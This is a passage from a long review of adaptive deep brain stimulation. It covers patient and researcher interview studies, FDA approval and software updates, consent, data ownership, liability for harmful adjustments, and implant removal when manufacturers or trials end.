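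Interviews are also a poor way to find out whether stimulation affects mood, because depression is common in severe epilepsy. A comparison with sham stimulation is much better because it can separate the effects of stimulation from those of the illness. Haag and colleagues cite an RNS trial of 191 people that found no significant difference between the treatment and sham groups in events related to suicidality. All six people affected had a history of depression or anxiety, or scored as depressed on a questionnaire. Six cases are too few to rule out a modest effect.

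### People in adaptive DBS trials

Amanda Merner, who led the study of desired control, later led a study of people in five American trials of adaptive DBS. For *Participant perceptions of changes in psychosocial domains* (2023), Merner, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues interviewed 21 participants before surgery or before the device was turned on, and again about six months after surgery. Eight had Parkinson's disease, five obsessive-compulsive disorder, four Tourette's syndrome, three essential tremor and one dystonia.

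The interviewers explained that the device changes its stimulation automatically in response to brain activity and asked participants how they felt about that. Seventeen of the 21 had no concerns. Two wanted to be able to switch the device off in case of sudden side effects, and the other two thought their reactions to changes in stimulation made them poor candidates for automatic adjustment. Nobody described feeling like a robot, a fear common in the academic literature, though one man jokingly called himself a "cyborg" at an airport.

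Ten of the 21 participants described a change in their sense of identity, and the other 11 felt no clear change. Eight of the ten said that they had returned, or were returning, to who they had been before the illness. A participant with dystonia reported a new identity: "Every time I go and get reprogrammed, there's another new me." The tenth had become less driven in business and couldn't tell whether age or the device was responsible. Eighteen of the 21 said that their autonomy had improved, often because they could again do ordinary things such as work, run errands or look after themselves. Nobody regretted having DBS.

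These are very good results for DBS, but they are weaker evidence about adaptive DBS than they appear. The five trials were at different stages, and some participants had not received any adaptive stimulation by the second interview. The man who joked about being a cyborg was still looking forward to being among the first to have it, so his lack of concern was a prediction about how he would feel.

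A participant with essential tremor reported that just thinking about their hands, or paying attention to them, turned on the automatic stimulation. The trial team was trying to fix the problem. Brown's analysis of brain-triggered stimulation would predict this kind of false command. The same participant had a frightening episode during a study visit, when the stimulation briefly went too high. It felt like a stroke, with total loss of control of the body. The participant attributed the episode to a mistaken change of settings, which can happen with any kind of DBS.

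The sample was also too small to show that rare harms are absent. Merner and colleagues note that between 1% and 15% of people develop problems such as compulsive gambling after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, and that only nine of their participants had electrodes there. The chance that none of the nine would have such a problem is:

```
if the true rate is 1%:    0.99^9 = 91%
if the true rate is 15%:   0.85^9 = 23%
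```

Even at the highest rate, nearly a quarter of studies this size would find no cases. Merner and colleagues also did not interview caregivers. Participants may have wanted to please the interviewers, although the interviewers came from an institution that was not running the trials.

Benjamin Stecher was also enthusiastic about adaptive DBS until it stopped working well for him. Several of the 17 unconcerned participants might feel as he does after a few bad weeks, since people can reasonably trust an automatic device while it works and want more control when it doesn't.

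### What the researchers worry about

Many of the people who build and test these devices are more worried than the patients. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed 23 of them, nearly all working on adaptive DBS. Data privacy was the most common concern, raised in 91% of the interviews. Autonomy and control over stimulation came up in 57%, and effects on personality and identity in 30%. These percentages measure how many researchers raised each subject when asked about ethics, not how serious they thought it was.

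One researcher imagined a device that monitors someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder for hypomania. The patient has a wonderful weekend at a family wedding, the device misclassifies it as hypomania and adjusts the stimulation, and the patient becomes depressed again. Another researcher thought automatic control would feel more intrusive for mood than for tremor, because people see a tremor as a dysfunction and their mood as part of who they are. A third wondered whether patients can really consent in advance to a treatment that keeps changing.

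Others were less concerned. One said that patients understood how their devices worked and trusted the people in charge of them. Another pointed out that trial participants could switch from adaptive to conventional stimulation at any time.

The researchers and the patients don't really contradict each other. The patients described six months with a device that had mostly helped them, while many of the researchers imagined what could go wrong, often with psychiatric devices that few people have yet used. An effect like the one in the wedding example could also be hard for a patient to report. If the device cut short her happiness, she might conclude that the weekend had worn her out.

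One researcher proposed a device that would alert the patient when it was about to reduce stimulation, so that she could override the change. This might have suited Stecher very well, but Patient 3 in the NeuroVista study found constant messages about her brain unbearable. A patient should be able to choose how often the device alerts her, or to receive no alerts.

### Does stimulation change personality?

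For years, philosophers have described DBS as a threat to personality and identity. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argued that this literature had become a "bubble" whose claims went well beyond the evidence. Gilbert also led the NeuroVista interviews, so he was familiar with patients who reported disturbing changes.

Shaw and colleagues summarise the argument that researchers kept citing the same few studies in influential papers and misread them. Those studies had found that patients struggled to readjust to work, marriage and social life after DBS, and later writers took this as proof that the stimulation had changed their personalities. Researchers also often failed to allow for other causes, such as disease progression, earlier psychiatric problems and changes in medication. For example, Merner and colleagues attribute some of the apathy seen after DBS for Parkinson's to doctors reducing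 patients' dopamine drugs after the operation.

The review by Shaw and colleagues supports the complaint about evidence. Of the 77 publications they included, 65 were opinion pieces, literature reviews or similar work, 10 were interview studies, and 2 presented quantitative data. The imbalance is striking, even though they searched specifically for discussions of ethics, which would favour opinion pieces.

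Several philosophers replied, including Bluhm and Cabrera in *It's Not Just Counting That Counts* and Pugh and colleagues, who thought the concern was exaggerated but not baseless. There are two good reasons not to dismiss the whole subject. A change that affects one patient in fifty may be disastrous for that patient, and counting studies does not help her live with it. A change can also matter whatever its cause. If a man's marriage fails because he no longer needs his wife to look after him, he needs help, even though the stimulation did not alter his character.

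For *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*, Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2020) interviewed people before and after DBS for Parkinson's disease. Participants described both good and bad changes in personality, which some but not all attributed to the stimulation. The researchers conclude that the risk of such changes deserves attention alongside the benefits to movement and the changes that the disease and its drugs cause anyway.

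Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen are right that the evidence doesn't support the claim that DBS commonly changes personality. For adaptive DBS in particular, there is hardly any evidence either way. But their argument is no reason to stop asking patients about personality changes, since they were objecting to the shortage of evidence.

### A better study

Interviews are useful for finding experiences that nobody thought to measure. No standard questionnaire would have included an item about a warning light that made someone feel ill all day. A single credible report can show that something happens, but researchers need many more people to learn how often it happens and a comparison to learn why.

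A better study would begin before surgery. Each patient would describe the traits and activities that matter most to her, and a relative would do the same in a separate interview. Without these accounts, a patient who says afterwards that she is "back to her old self" has only her memory to compare with. Gilbert and colleagues found in an earlier study of 17 people with DBS that those who had felt most alienated by their illness before the operation felt most estranged from themselves after it, so how patients feel before surgery may help explain how they feel afterwards.

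Some studies already do parts of this. Thomson and colleagues interviewed people before and after surgery. Mayo Clinic's *Patient Experiences of Neuromodulation for Epilepsy* describes a study that recruits one group before implantation and includes parents or guardians alongside teenage patients. *The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, by Boulicault, Goering and colleagues, reports that psychiatric trials often make family support a condition of enrolment, so relatives should be easy to find.

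No interview study described here has compared adaptive and continuous stimulation blind. In such a study, clinicians would spend equal time tuning both modes, and the device would then switch between them in random order, perhaps for a month at a time and at least twice each. The patient, the relative and the interviewer would not know which mode was running. If the patient felt less like herself in every adaptive month and in no continuous month, the automatic adjustment would be a likely cause, because her illness, the surgery and the implant would be much the same throughout. Detecting effects that take many months to build up would require longer periods.

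The interviews should ask about particular events as well as general feelings. For example, did the patient do what she had planned that week? Did she make a decision that surprised her, or that she now regrets? Did she want to change the stimulation, and could she? The researchers would compare her answers with a relative's, and with records of her medication, the stimulation current and every override. They should also ask everyone to guess which mode was running, since three of the four men in the blinded UCSF trial could often tell.

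Such a study would need far more people than most interview studies have. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a problem that affects one patient in twenty, researchers would need 59 patients:

```
1 − 0.95^59 = 95%
```

One case would not show what caused a change in a patient's sense of agency or identity. Long interviews with 59 patients and 59 relatives, repeated over several months, would be expensive. To reduce the cost, researchers could ask everyone a short set of questions in each period and reserve the long interviews for patients whose answers change or whose relatives disagree with them.

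Researchers should publish those disagreements rather than average them away. Shaw and colleagues note that families sometimes mourn the loss of familiar traits while the patient feels liberated. A wife who says her husband has become selfish may have noticed the start of a mania that he can't see. She may also be used to a man who was too ill to argue. The interviewer would need to ask both of them what he now does differently, and ask him again during the next blinded period.

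## Approving, updating and supervising the device

Most people with an adaptive stimulator will never take part in a study like that. They rely on regulators to check the device before it goes on sale, and on a clinic and a manufacturer to monitor it afterwards.

### What the FDA asks of a closed-loop device

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Saver and Saver (2026), a law professor and a neurologist, explain in *Neural Implants* that makers of devices in the riskiest class generally have to submit clinical trials before selling them. NeuroPace needed 16 years and more than $315 million to get RNS approved. But trials are usually much shorter than the time patients spend with an implant. The FDA leaves most questions about long-term effects to surveillance after sale, and Saver and Saver doubt that this surveillance is as strong as it is assumed to be.

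The FDA's main advice on devices that adjust themselves is in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). Its examples are mostly hospital machines and insulin pumps. The FDA says only that parts of the advice may apply to neurostimulators, which raise further questions because people use them for so long. The advice isn't binding, and RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the final version included changes manufacturers had requested.

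Much of it still fits adaptive DBS well. The FDA wants makers to measure how closely a sensor's signal follows what the device is trying to control, in all the kinds of patients who will use it, and to account for delay and drift. It gives the example of a machine that supplies oxygen to newborn babies. The machine is meant to control oxygen in the arteries, but it has to rely on a pulse oximeter, which estimates that oxygen through the skin. Beta power tracks a patient's symptoms much less closely than a pulse oximeter tracks oxygen in the arteries.

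*Disturbances* include other drugs, movement, meals, daily rhythms and the progress of the disease. Makers should test the device under the worst conditions they can foresee as well as typical ones. For adaptive DBS, the worst conditions would include dyskinesia that contaminates the recording.

*Fallback* is what the device does when it detects a fault. It should move to a safe mode, show the user why, and let someone take over with enough time to react. The FDA also suggests a warning when a device has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target. One patient in the Berlin study spent most of the day in roughly that state. Benjamin Stecher's stimulation instead kept dropping to its minimum, and an engineer worried mainly about overdoses might not think to add an alarm for that.

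Two other requests bear on whose goals the device serves. Makers should explain where the device relies on a single measurement when a doctor would make a full assessment, and they should state whether the device chooses its own therapeutic target. The clinician chooses the target for the Percept, but it could be much less clear who or what chooses it when a device uses a learned controller.

The FDA also warns that automation can hide a patient's decline. If a device keeps a reading normal by steadily increasing the dose, nobody may notice that the patient needs more and more treatment. A clinician should therefore look at the trends in both current and beta.

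### What the February 2025 approval covered

The FDA approved adaptive DBS as a supplement (P960009/S478) to its existing approval of Medtronic's system. The supplement added an optional programming feature. It did not cover a new implant, disease or brain target, so Medtronic submitted no new animal studies. The evidence consisted of software checks, tests of whether outside electrical interference could disrupt the sensing, and the ADAPT-PD trial.

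The official eligibility criteria are the same as for continuous DBS. They are broader than the trial's criteria, which excluded people with high depression scores or pumps that deliver Parkinson's drugs. The FDA found the feature safe and effective for "carefully selected patients", but acknowledged that the characteristics of those who may benefit are unclear. Clinicians can check whether a patient has a usable signal, but they have little else to guide their selection.

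The agency's summary also explains why the trial changed its definition of success. FDA reviewers found that the original definition made a false positive too likely, and a stricter two-hour limit replaced it. The change came too late to allow a formal statistical test.

No outside advisory panel reviewed the application. The FDA said it largely duplicated information the panel had already seen. That is fair for the electrodes and the surgery, but the algorithm was new, and a public meeting would have been a good place to discuss the weak endpoint. The agency did check for bias among the investigators. Three of the 12 had received significant payments besides those for running the study, but after its analysis the FDA found no reason to doubt the data.

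The FDA's approval depends heavily on what clinics do. The agency advises them to allow plenty of time for the first programming session, see patients regularly for at least the first two months, and offer prompt unscheduled visits. Most stimulation-related problems in the trial cleared up when someone reprogrammed the device, switched modes or paused adaptation. A hospital with a six-month waiting list can't offer the conditions under which the FDA judged the benefits to outweigh the risks, even if it buys the same device.

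In Europe, a manufacturer applies for approval not to a single agency but to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to assess devices. The January 2025 approval that Medtronic announced covered the United Kingdom as well as the European Union. EU law also requires makers of high-risk implants to keep gathering clinical evidence after sale and to update their safety reports every year.

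### Changing the algorithm later

The FDA approved the first Percept model in June 2020 without assessing its dormant adaptive software. After the 2025 approval, clinicians could turn the feature on wirelessly, according to Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson’s aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals*. A new controller could one day reach patients just as easily, whether it is better or worse than the current one.

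A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to an approved device. That would be slow for an algorithm that improves every few months. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes it wants to make, how it will test them, what results they must achieve and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes later without applying again. A change outside the plan, such as treating a new disease, still needs a review.

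Suppose a manufacturer wants software that moves the thresholds when a patient's signal drifts. Its plan might let the software move them by up to 10% a month, forbid it from touching the stimulation limits, and require the company to restore the old version if patients get worse. (A clinician who changes a threshold by hand needs no such plan, because the approved device already allows it.)

The most important part of that plan would be the test for success. If the company only has to show that beta stays between the thresholds for more of the day, an update could pass even if it leaves patients moving more slowly. The FDA and the manufacturer agree on the test, so patients have no direct say unless one of the two consults them. A plan for adaptive DBS should at least require evidence from patients' diaries or ratings.

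People who build AI-driven implants recognise this problem. *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* (van Stuijvenberg, Broekman and colleagues, 2024) reports on four focus groups with 19 developers of hearing, vision and speech implants. Most were researchers or clinicians, and none of the groups discussed DBS or RNS. Their main concerns were accuracy and reliability. The hearing group pointed out that an algorithm could remove background noise very well but still serve the user badly if it also distorted voices.

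Some of them wanted a hearing implant to work out by itself what the user wanted to hear, while one preferred to let users choose, as hearing people do. A developer of vision implants said that users can learn the blind spots of simple software more easily than those of a complex AI system. The same is probably true of brain stimulators. A patient whose device uses a crude threshold can learn that it reacts badly to long walks, but a software update might suddenly make that knowledge useless. She should know when the software changes and what to look out for.

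The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for changes that a maker specifies in advance. The Percept probably falls outside the Act because people wrote its rules and enter its thresholds. A controller that learned its rule from data would probably count as high-risk AI, although the Act's requirements for such medical devices had not yet taken effect in late 2026.

### What a patient can agree to

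Because the current depends on the patient's brain activity, a clinician cannot tell her exactly how much she will receive at a given future time, but can tell her the highest and lowest current she could receive, what makes it change, how quickly it changes, how to pause it, and which of her symptoms the signal does not reflect. The clinician should also tell her that more than half of ADAPT-PD participants had a stimulation-related problem while clinicians were finding the settings, and that the FDA considers battery life less predictable in adaptive mode.

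A patient considering adaptive DBS may have seen the claim that 98% of patients preferred it. When researchers asked at the end of the evaluation phase, 28 of 40 people preferred dual-threshold adaptive DBS to continuous DBS, and 22 of 33 preferred the single-threshold mode. About 70% is still a good result, and a more useful figure for her decision.

Patients' satisfaction with what they were told is a poor test of consent. Parsons, Skolnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*, interviewed 16 American patients and research participants. Fifteen said that doctors or researchers had generally given them enough information beforehand. Yet 11 also named things they wished they had known, such as how likely the device was to fail, how its side effects might affect them, and what would happen to their data. Only half had used implants,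 and just one had Parkinson's disease, so the numbers can't be applied to adaptive DBS. But both answers could be honest, since people often discover what they needed to ask only after living with a device.

Consent also has to last for years, during which the device, the disease and the patient may all change. If clinicians asked for a new signature after every small adjustment, patients would soon stop reading the forms. A workable rule would depend on how far the change departs from what the patient originally accepted:

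| What changes | What the clinician should do |
| --- | --- |
| Thresholds, within the agreed stimulation limits | Tell the patient at the visit |
| The upper limit, or the signal the device follows | Explain the reason and ask |
| Adaptive mode comes on in an implant the patient already has | Go through full consent, including the option to stay on continuous DBS |
| Software starts to learn its own settings | Go through full consent, and keep the old version available |
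| The patient's memory or judgement declines | Ask again, with a person the patient chose earlier |

The third row covers people who received a Percept before 2025. They agreed to an implant that contained the adaptive software, but not necessarily to letting that software control their treatment.

### Who watches the device in the clinic

Stanslaski and colleagues report that clinicians in ADAPT-PD could see how much of each day the signal spent above, below or between the thresholds. This is a quick way to spot a stuck device, provided somebody looks at the data. The FDA recommends regular visits for about the first two months but sets no timetable for the years that follow. Trial participants had four scheduled visits over about ten months, then one every six months if they stayed on.

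The implant keeps only about 60 days of averages, so if visits are six months apart and nobody reads it in between, roughly two-thirds of the record will be gone by the time the patient comes in. Her memory or diary would then be the only record of a bad spell in the second month.

The person reading the record may not work for the hospital. For *How physician relationships with neurotechnology companies impact clinical practice* (2026), Parsons, Mwobobia and colleagues interviewed 13 American physicians. Nine used implanted brain stimulators, six treated epilepsy and four treated Parkinson's disease. The study accepted only physicians who already had professional relationships with companies, so it excluded doctors who avoid the industry.

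All 13 saw benefits in these relationships. Company staff had trained 11 of them, and several relied on such staff to fix technical problems. One surgeon valued suggestions from RNS representatives about where to cut and how much bone to remove, because the representatives had watched many more of these operations. A patient would probably want her surgeon to use that expertise.

Nine of the physicians also described conflicts between the companies' priorities and their own. One said that a company had rewarded its sales staff for selling more machines rather than for helping clinics treat more patients. The same physician had heard that one manufacturer's trainers told new users of magnetic brain stimulation that patients didn't really need ear protection, contrary to treatment guidelines. Six complained about transparency. Despite repeated requests, one had not received adequate data from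 a company on which patients its device failed to help, information that clinicians who offer adaptive DBS also need.

The physicians disagreed about whether any of this affected their own decisions. Some thought a representative's presence alone influenced what doctors prescribed. Others trusted their own rules and case conferences to keep them objective. Interviews can't settle this, because doctors can't report a bias they aren't aware of.

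Company staff already do much of the routine programming for spinal cord stimulators, which treat chronic pain. One physician said that doctors in that field choose a device based on whether a company representative will do the programming, which "blurs the boundaries" between company and clinic. The physician thought that in DBS, the neurologist's own training and comfort with the software mattered more. Adaptive mode might reduce that difference, because it takes extra visits and unfamiliar skills, and a busy neurologist may be glad to let a company specialist set the thresholds.

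That would put an employee of the manufacturer in charge of compromises such as the one between stiffness and slurred speech. Seven of the 16 people in the patient interviews had dealt directly with a company representative, and six of those seven had implants. Eleven of the 16 wanted to know about ties between doctors, universities and companies. At a minimum, the clinic should tell the patient who employs the person operating the tablet. The representative can explain the menus, but the clinician should decide with the patient what the settings should achieve, approve the limits and record the reasons.

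### Who holds the recordings

A patient's recordings may be stored in the implant, on a clinician's tablet, in hospital files and in a company database. One physician in the 2026 interviews used three tablets for three manufacturers' DBS systems, none of which connected to the hospital's electronic records. Staff either typed in the numbers by hand, which can lead to mistakes, or saved a screenshot that nobody could analyse later.

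HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, generally entitles a patient to copies of the records her clinic uses in her care. If the clinic saved only a screenshot of a graph, that may be all she gets. The manufacturer may hold much more detailed data, but her right to obtain it is less certain. In Europe, a patient can ask any organisation that controls her identifiable data for a copy, including the manufacturer.

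Companies want recordings because they can train algorithms on them, as NeuroPace did with ECoG Assistant. Under HIPAA, an organisation that lawfully holds health data can usually use it for training without asking the patient again, once it has removed identifying details to the required standard.

Many patients might agree if asked. Of the 16 people interviewed by Parsons and colleagues, 13 supported sharing neural data with companies and 12 with government agencies, often because they wanted to help other people. But seven had concerns about how others would share or use the data, and half wanted their names removed first. One man who had worn a non-invasive device knew that it was constantly transmitting but hadn't understood what the data were for. General support for research is weak evidence that a patient would approve of a particular commercial use. The clinic should ask about training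 separately, and refusing should not affect the patient's treatment.

New laws on neural data add limited protection for implant patients. California and Colorado added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, but both states largely exempt medical information that HIPAA already covers. The laws therefore do more for someone who buys a brain-sensing headband than for someone with a Percept. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, but it is not legally binding.

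Brain recordings may not always need special rules. Saver and Saver warn against "neuroexceptionalism", treating neural implants as unique when other therapies raise many of the same problems. A ten-minute average of beta power probably reveals less about a person than her list of prescriptions. Recordings from an implant that tracks depression or craving could reveal much more, and some developers in the focus groups feared that speech implants might pick up words a user never meant to say. It would make more sense to base protection on what someone could learn from the data than on the organ they came from.

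### Who answers for a harmful adjustment

Suppose a woman with adaptive DBS goes for a walk. Her movements contaminate the recording, the device registers this as high beta and raises the current, and she develops dyskinesia, falls and breaks her hip. The device followed its rule correctly. Her neurologist set the upper limit on the current, the manufacturer designed the sensor and its filters, and the hospital cancelled her last check-up because it was short of staff.

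One approach is to hold the clinician responsible because they chose the settings. That is reasonable if the clinician ignored earlier signs of trouble, but unfair if they had no way of knowing that the filters would fail. It could also discourage doctors from offering adaptive mode.

American law nevertheless pushes many claims in that direction. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a device's design or labelling was unsafe. A patient can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's requirements, or a doctor for negligence. So the woman might find it easier to sue the neurologist, who could not change the algorithm, than the company that wrote it.

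Alternatively, the law could make the manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The EU is moving further in this direction with new liability rules for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The rules explicitly treat software as a product and cover defects caused by updates under the manufacturer's control. Courts can also presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. These rules put the cost of harm on the party best able to improve the sensor. But the woman would still have to persuade a court that the device was defective, and the company could reply that no sensor is perfect and that it had warned doctors about movement.

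A third proposal is a no-fault fund, which would compensate patients for serious injuries from automatic adjustments without deciding who was to blame. It suits cases like this one, in which several people made defensible choices and the patient was still hurt. Companies and clinics might become careless if a fund always paid. Charging manufacturers more when their devices cause more claims would reduce that risk, and patients could keep the right to sue for negligence.

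The fairest way to divide responsibility for injuries would be by what each party controls. Clinicians would answer for the limits they set and the follow-up they provide, manufacturers for sensors, default settings and updates, and hospitals for staffing. A fund would cover any other injuries. The patient should not have to pay for an injury merely because she could have pressed pause, since she may not have known that anything was wrong until she fell.

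All of these schemes need evidence of what the device did. In its advice on closed-loop devices, the FDA recommends that they log mode changes, clinicians' interventions and users' inputs, so that investigators can work out the cause of a failure. The Percept's ten-minute averages might show that the current was high around the time of the fall, but they could not show whether her steps had raised it. The Percept keeps even those averages for only about two months, so the clinic should download them as soon as it hears about the fall, and give her a copy.

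## Planning for removal, the end of a trial and company failure

A clinic can read an implant's recordings or change its thresholds only while someone, usually the manufacturer, supplies the software, chargers and spare parts. But an implant can outlast the company that made it or the trial that paid for it. The patient then has to choose between living with an unsupported device and having another operation to remove it.

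### NeuroVista, from implantation to removal

NeuroVista's device, which only gave warnings, is the best-documented case. The New Yorker's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021) follows Rita Leggett, who received the implant in Melbourne in November 2010, when she was 49. She had had epilepsy all her life, and after one fall during a seizure, surgeons had to rebuild her jaw with a piece of her rib.

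For the first couple of months, the patients' recordings were so strange that the researchers almost abandoned the trial. They later realised that the brain was reacting to the surgery. Once the device had recorded about six of Leggett's typical seizures, the team could tailor an algorithm to her. It warned her about fifteen minutes before an expected seizure, which gave her time to take a drug, and she stopped having seizures. Ten patients completed the trial, but the device was remarkably effective for only three of them. Leggett felt that she and the device had become one, and her words closely match those of Patient 6 in the interviews that Gilbert and colleagues published in 2017.

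NeuroVista spent $70 million and then could not find enough new investors. In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her that the company had closed and the implant would have to come out. If a lead broke, the battery failed or the wound became infected, the company would not be able to help. Her husband asked whether he could do anything so that she could keep it. According to MIT Technology Review, the couple offered to remortgage their house to buy the device. The trial team let her keep it as long as they could, and then she went back to Melbourne to have it removed.

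Leggett received no counselling afterwards. When the philosopher Frederic Gilbert rang her in 2015, she said that nobody else had asked about her experience. When The New Yorker's reporter visited in January 2020, she wept and said she missed the device. But she had learned to recognise an odd feeling that came before a seizure, which she had rarely noticed before the trial because her seizures left her so confused. She took a pill whenever she felt it and was still free of seizures. She said she would love to have another implant.

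Unlike Leggett, who lost her device too soon, Hannah Galvin may have kept hers too long. She joined the trial at 22, and her warning light flashed constantly because she was having up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed, like Patient 3 in the 2017 interviews, and felt that nobody at NeuroVista took her complaints seriously. She was very relieved when doctors removed the device.

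### Against her will, or for her safety?

A 2023 MIT Technology Review headline said that Leggett's implant was removed "against her will". *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews with one patient over six years. It reports lasting trauma after the removal and says that the removal "robbed" her of abilities she had gained with the device. It treats this as potential evidence that her rights were infringed. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) also treats the removal as non-voluntary, and the Star-Telegram reports that Ienca compared it to taking out an organ.

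The New Yorker describes the same grief but a much gentler process. The people around Leggett sympathised, and the company's closure made removal "inevitable".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Surgeons can't normally operate on a competent adult who refuses, so Leggett presumably consented to the operation. She could consent without wanting it, since the company's closure had taken away the option she wanted, a working device with support, and she had to choose from what was left. "Against her will" fairly describes her wishes, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that doctors overrode a refusal.

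The publications also draw on fewer independent sources than their number suggests. Gilbert interviewed Leggett for the research papers and was a source for both magazine articles. But his co-author Mark Cook was first author on the report of the trial's main results, so the criticism did not come only from outsiders.

### Could she have kept it safely?

Leggett had a strong case for keeping the implant. She was competent, she had lived with it for three years, and it had stopped her seizures. It delivered no current, so a malfunction could not have overstimulated her brain.

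But it could have failed without her noticing. If her brain activity had changed, or the electrodes had begun to record it less well, nobody would have retrained the algorithm. She might then have seen no red light, got into a bath and had a seizure in the water. The implant also needed an external charger, so it could have become useless if the charger broke. An infection would have required urgent surgery, with no company to advise the surgeon.

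Switching the implant off and leaving it in place, as many people do after trials, would have avoided an operation. But an inactive device would not have given Leggett the warnings she valued, and it could have complicated later MRI scans, which matter to someone with epilepsy.

The argument about her rights therefore depends on which right she is supposed to have had. A right to refuse surgery is well established and requires little of other people. If the doctors told her that the implant had to come out when she could have refused, they wronged her, but none of the accounts establishes whether they told her that. A right to a *working* device requires much more, because somebody has to employ engineers, make parts and answer the phone. Without that support, refusing removal would have given her perhaps a few more months or years with the device, with a growing risk of a missed warning.

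The best arrangement would probably have been to let her keep the device while it passed regular checks and to set aside money for its removal. That would have needed planning before November 2010, and by the time NeuroVista closed, its doctors had few good options.

Doctors may also want to remove an implant that the patient wants to keep. In 2013 a woman wrote to Gilbert about the DBS implant she had received in BROADEN, a trial for depression. After the operation she felt detached from herself and became suicidal. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant, but she refused because she thought it might still help. They told her she was not competent to decide. Gilbert found her emails perfectly rational and thought removal was arguably a violation of her human rights. Lucid emails are some evidence of competence, but they can't show whether the stimulation was affecting her judgement or how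 great the danger was. She needed an independent assessment, ideally with the stimulation turned down if that was safe.

### Does bonding with a device cancel earlier consent?

People who join a trial often sign a form saying that doctors will remove the implant at the end. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, argue that this signature may lose some of its authority if the patient later comes to depend on the device and experience it as part of herself. Their argument runs as follows:

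1. Before surgery, nobody can know what living with the implant will be like.
2. Over months of use, the patient may come to rely on it and to feel that its actions are her own.
3. Removing it would then take away part of how she acts, which she could not fully have imagined when she signed.
4. Her earlier consent to the implant and the research remains valid, but it does not settle whether doctors may now remove the device.

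Zhao and Lin argue that doctors don't normally hold a competent patient to an earlier medical instruction after she has changed her mind. This is their answer to the objection that people often make binding promises about an uncertain future. They also want trials to separate leaving the research from having the implant removed, so that a patient who is tired of study visits doesn't have to give up the device.

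Their conclusion is sensible, but most of it doesn't depend on bonding. A competent patient can refuse an operation whether or not she thinks of her implant as part of herself. Bonding matters more to the claim that somebody must keep the device working, but even there, dependence seems a better test. Someone whose stimulator lets him walk needs a new battery just as badly if he feels no attachment to the device. Only one of the six people in the 2017 interviews described the device as having become her.

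Psychiatric implants raise a further difficulty because stimulation may have created the patient's wish to keep them. In *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025) mention a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose symptoms did not improve but who became noticeably happier and asked to continue. Her bond with the device might be real but still be a poor guide to whether she should keep it.

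Zhao and Lin propose a five-step procedure. An ethics panel would assess how much the patient depends on the device, whether keeping it is safe, what she wants and whether anyone can support it, and would then decide. The default would be to let her keep a device she depends on.

The procedure would probably not have saved Leggett's implant. She would have passed the tests of dependence and preference but failed the test of support, because NeuroVista was out of business. When support is not feasible, the procedure still ends in removal, but with counselling and an acknowledgement of the loss, which would have been kinder than what happened to her. She could have kept the implant only if someone had arranged the support in advance.

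### Three other companies, and cuts to public funding

The companies below made different kinds of implant, and none made adaptive brain stimulators.

| Company | Implant | People affected | What they lost | What help came |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomic Technologies, closed in 2019 | Facial nerve stimulator for cluster headaches | Hundreds | Software for adjusting the implant | Another company later acquired the technology and worked on restoring support |
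| Nuvectra, bankrupt in 2019 | Spinal cord stimulator for chronic pain | Thousands | The maker's technical staff and supply of parts | Doctors could fit another company's stimulator, which meant more surgery |
| Second Sight, close to collapse in 2020 | Retinal implant for blindness | More than 350 | Repairs, upgrades and replacement parts | Very little; users relied on the equipment they had |

The University of Cape Town's *Debate and Provocations* (2025) describes one Autonomic Technologies patient, Markus Möllmann-Bohle, who trained as an electrical engineer and does some of the maintenance himself. Few patients could do that, and even he can't carry out the more advanced work.

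Implants can also lose support when a grant ends. Ian Burkhart, who was paralysed from the shoulders down, regained the use of his hand through a brain implant connected to a sleeve of electrodes on his arm. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that funding for his trial ended after seven and a half years. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported that cuts at the US National Institutes of Health had drawn attention to other people with experimental implants. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of them, who has DBS for depression: "If this turns off, I get sick again."

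Someone with an adaptive stimulator would face many of the same problems. Without the manufacturer's software, no clinician could adjust the thresholds when the signal drifts, and a patient whose handset broke could not pause adaptation.

Adaptive DBS devices can usually go back to continuous stimulation, which needs less supervision, an option that RNS patients don't have. A clinician who knows that support is about to end could find a good continuous setting while the software still works. When a battery runs down, another company's generator may also fit, as it did for most people in the AlphaDBS trial.

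### Why removal is a poor default for brain stimulators

Removing a brain stimulator ends a treatment, not just warnings like those from the NeuroVista device, and for some patients that is dangerous. Vooijs and colleagues found reports of a few people with Parkinson's disease who developed severe crises after doctors removed their DBS systems. The patients' heart rate and blood pressure became unstable, and some nearly died in intensive care. When stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder stops, symptoms can return worse than they were before treatment.

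The review covered 100 publications, 66 of them about DBS. Medical complications were a reason for removal in 83%, and infection was by far the most common. Hardware faults came up in 44 publications and lack of benefit in 26. Only seven discussed identity as an important part of the decision. Identity could matter more often than that, because 77 of the publications were medical papers, and surgeons are much more likely to record an infection than a patient's sense of loss.

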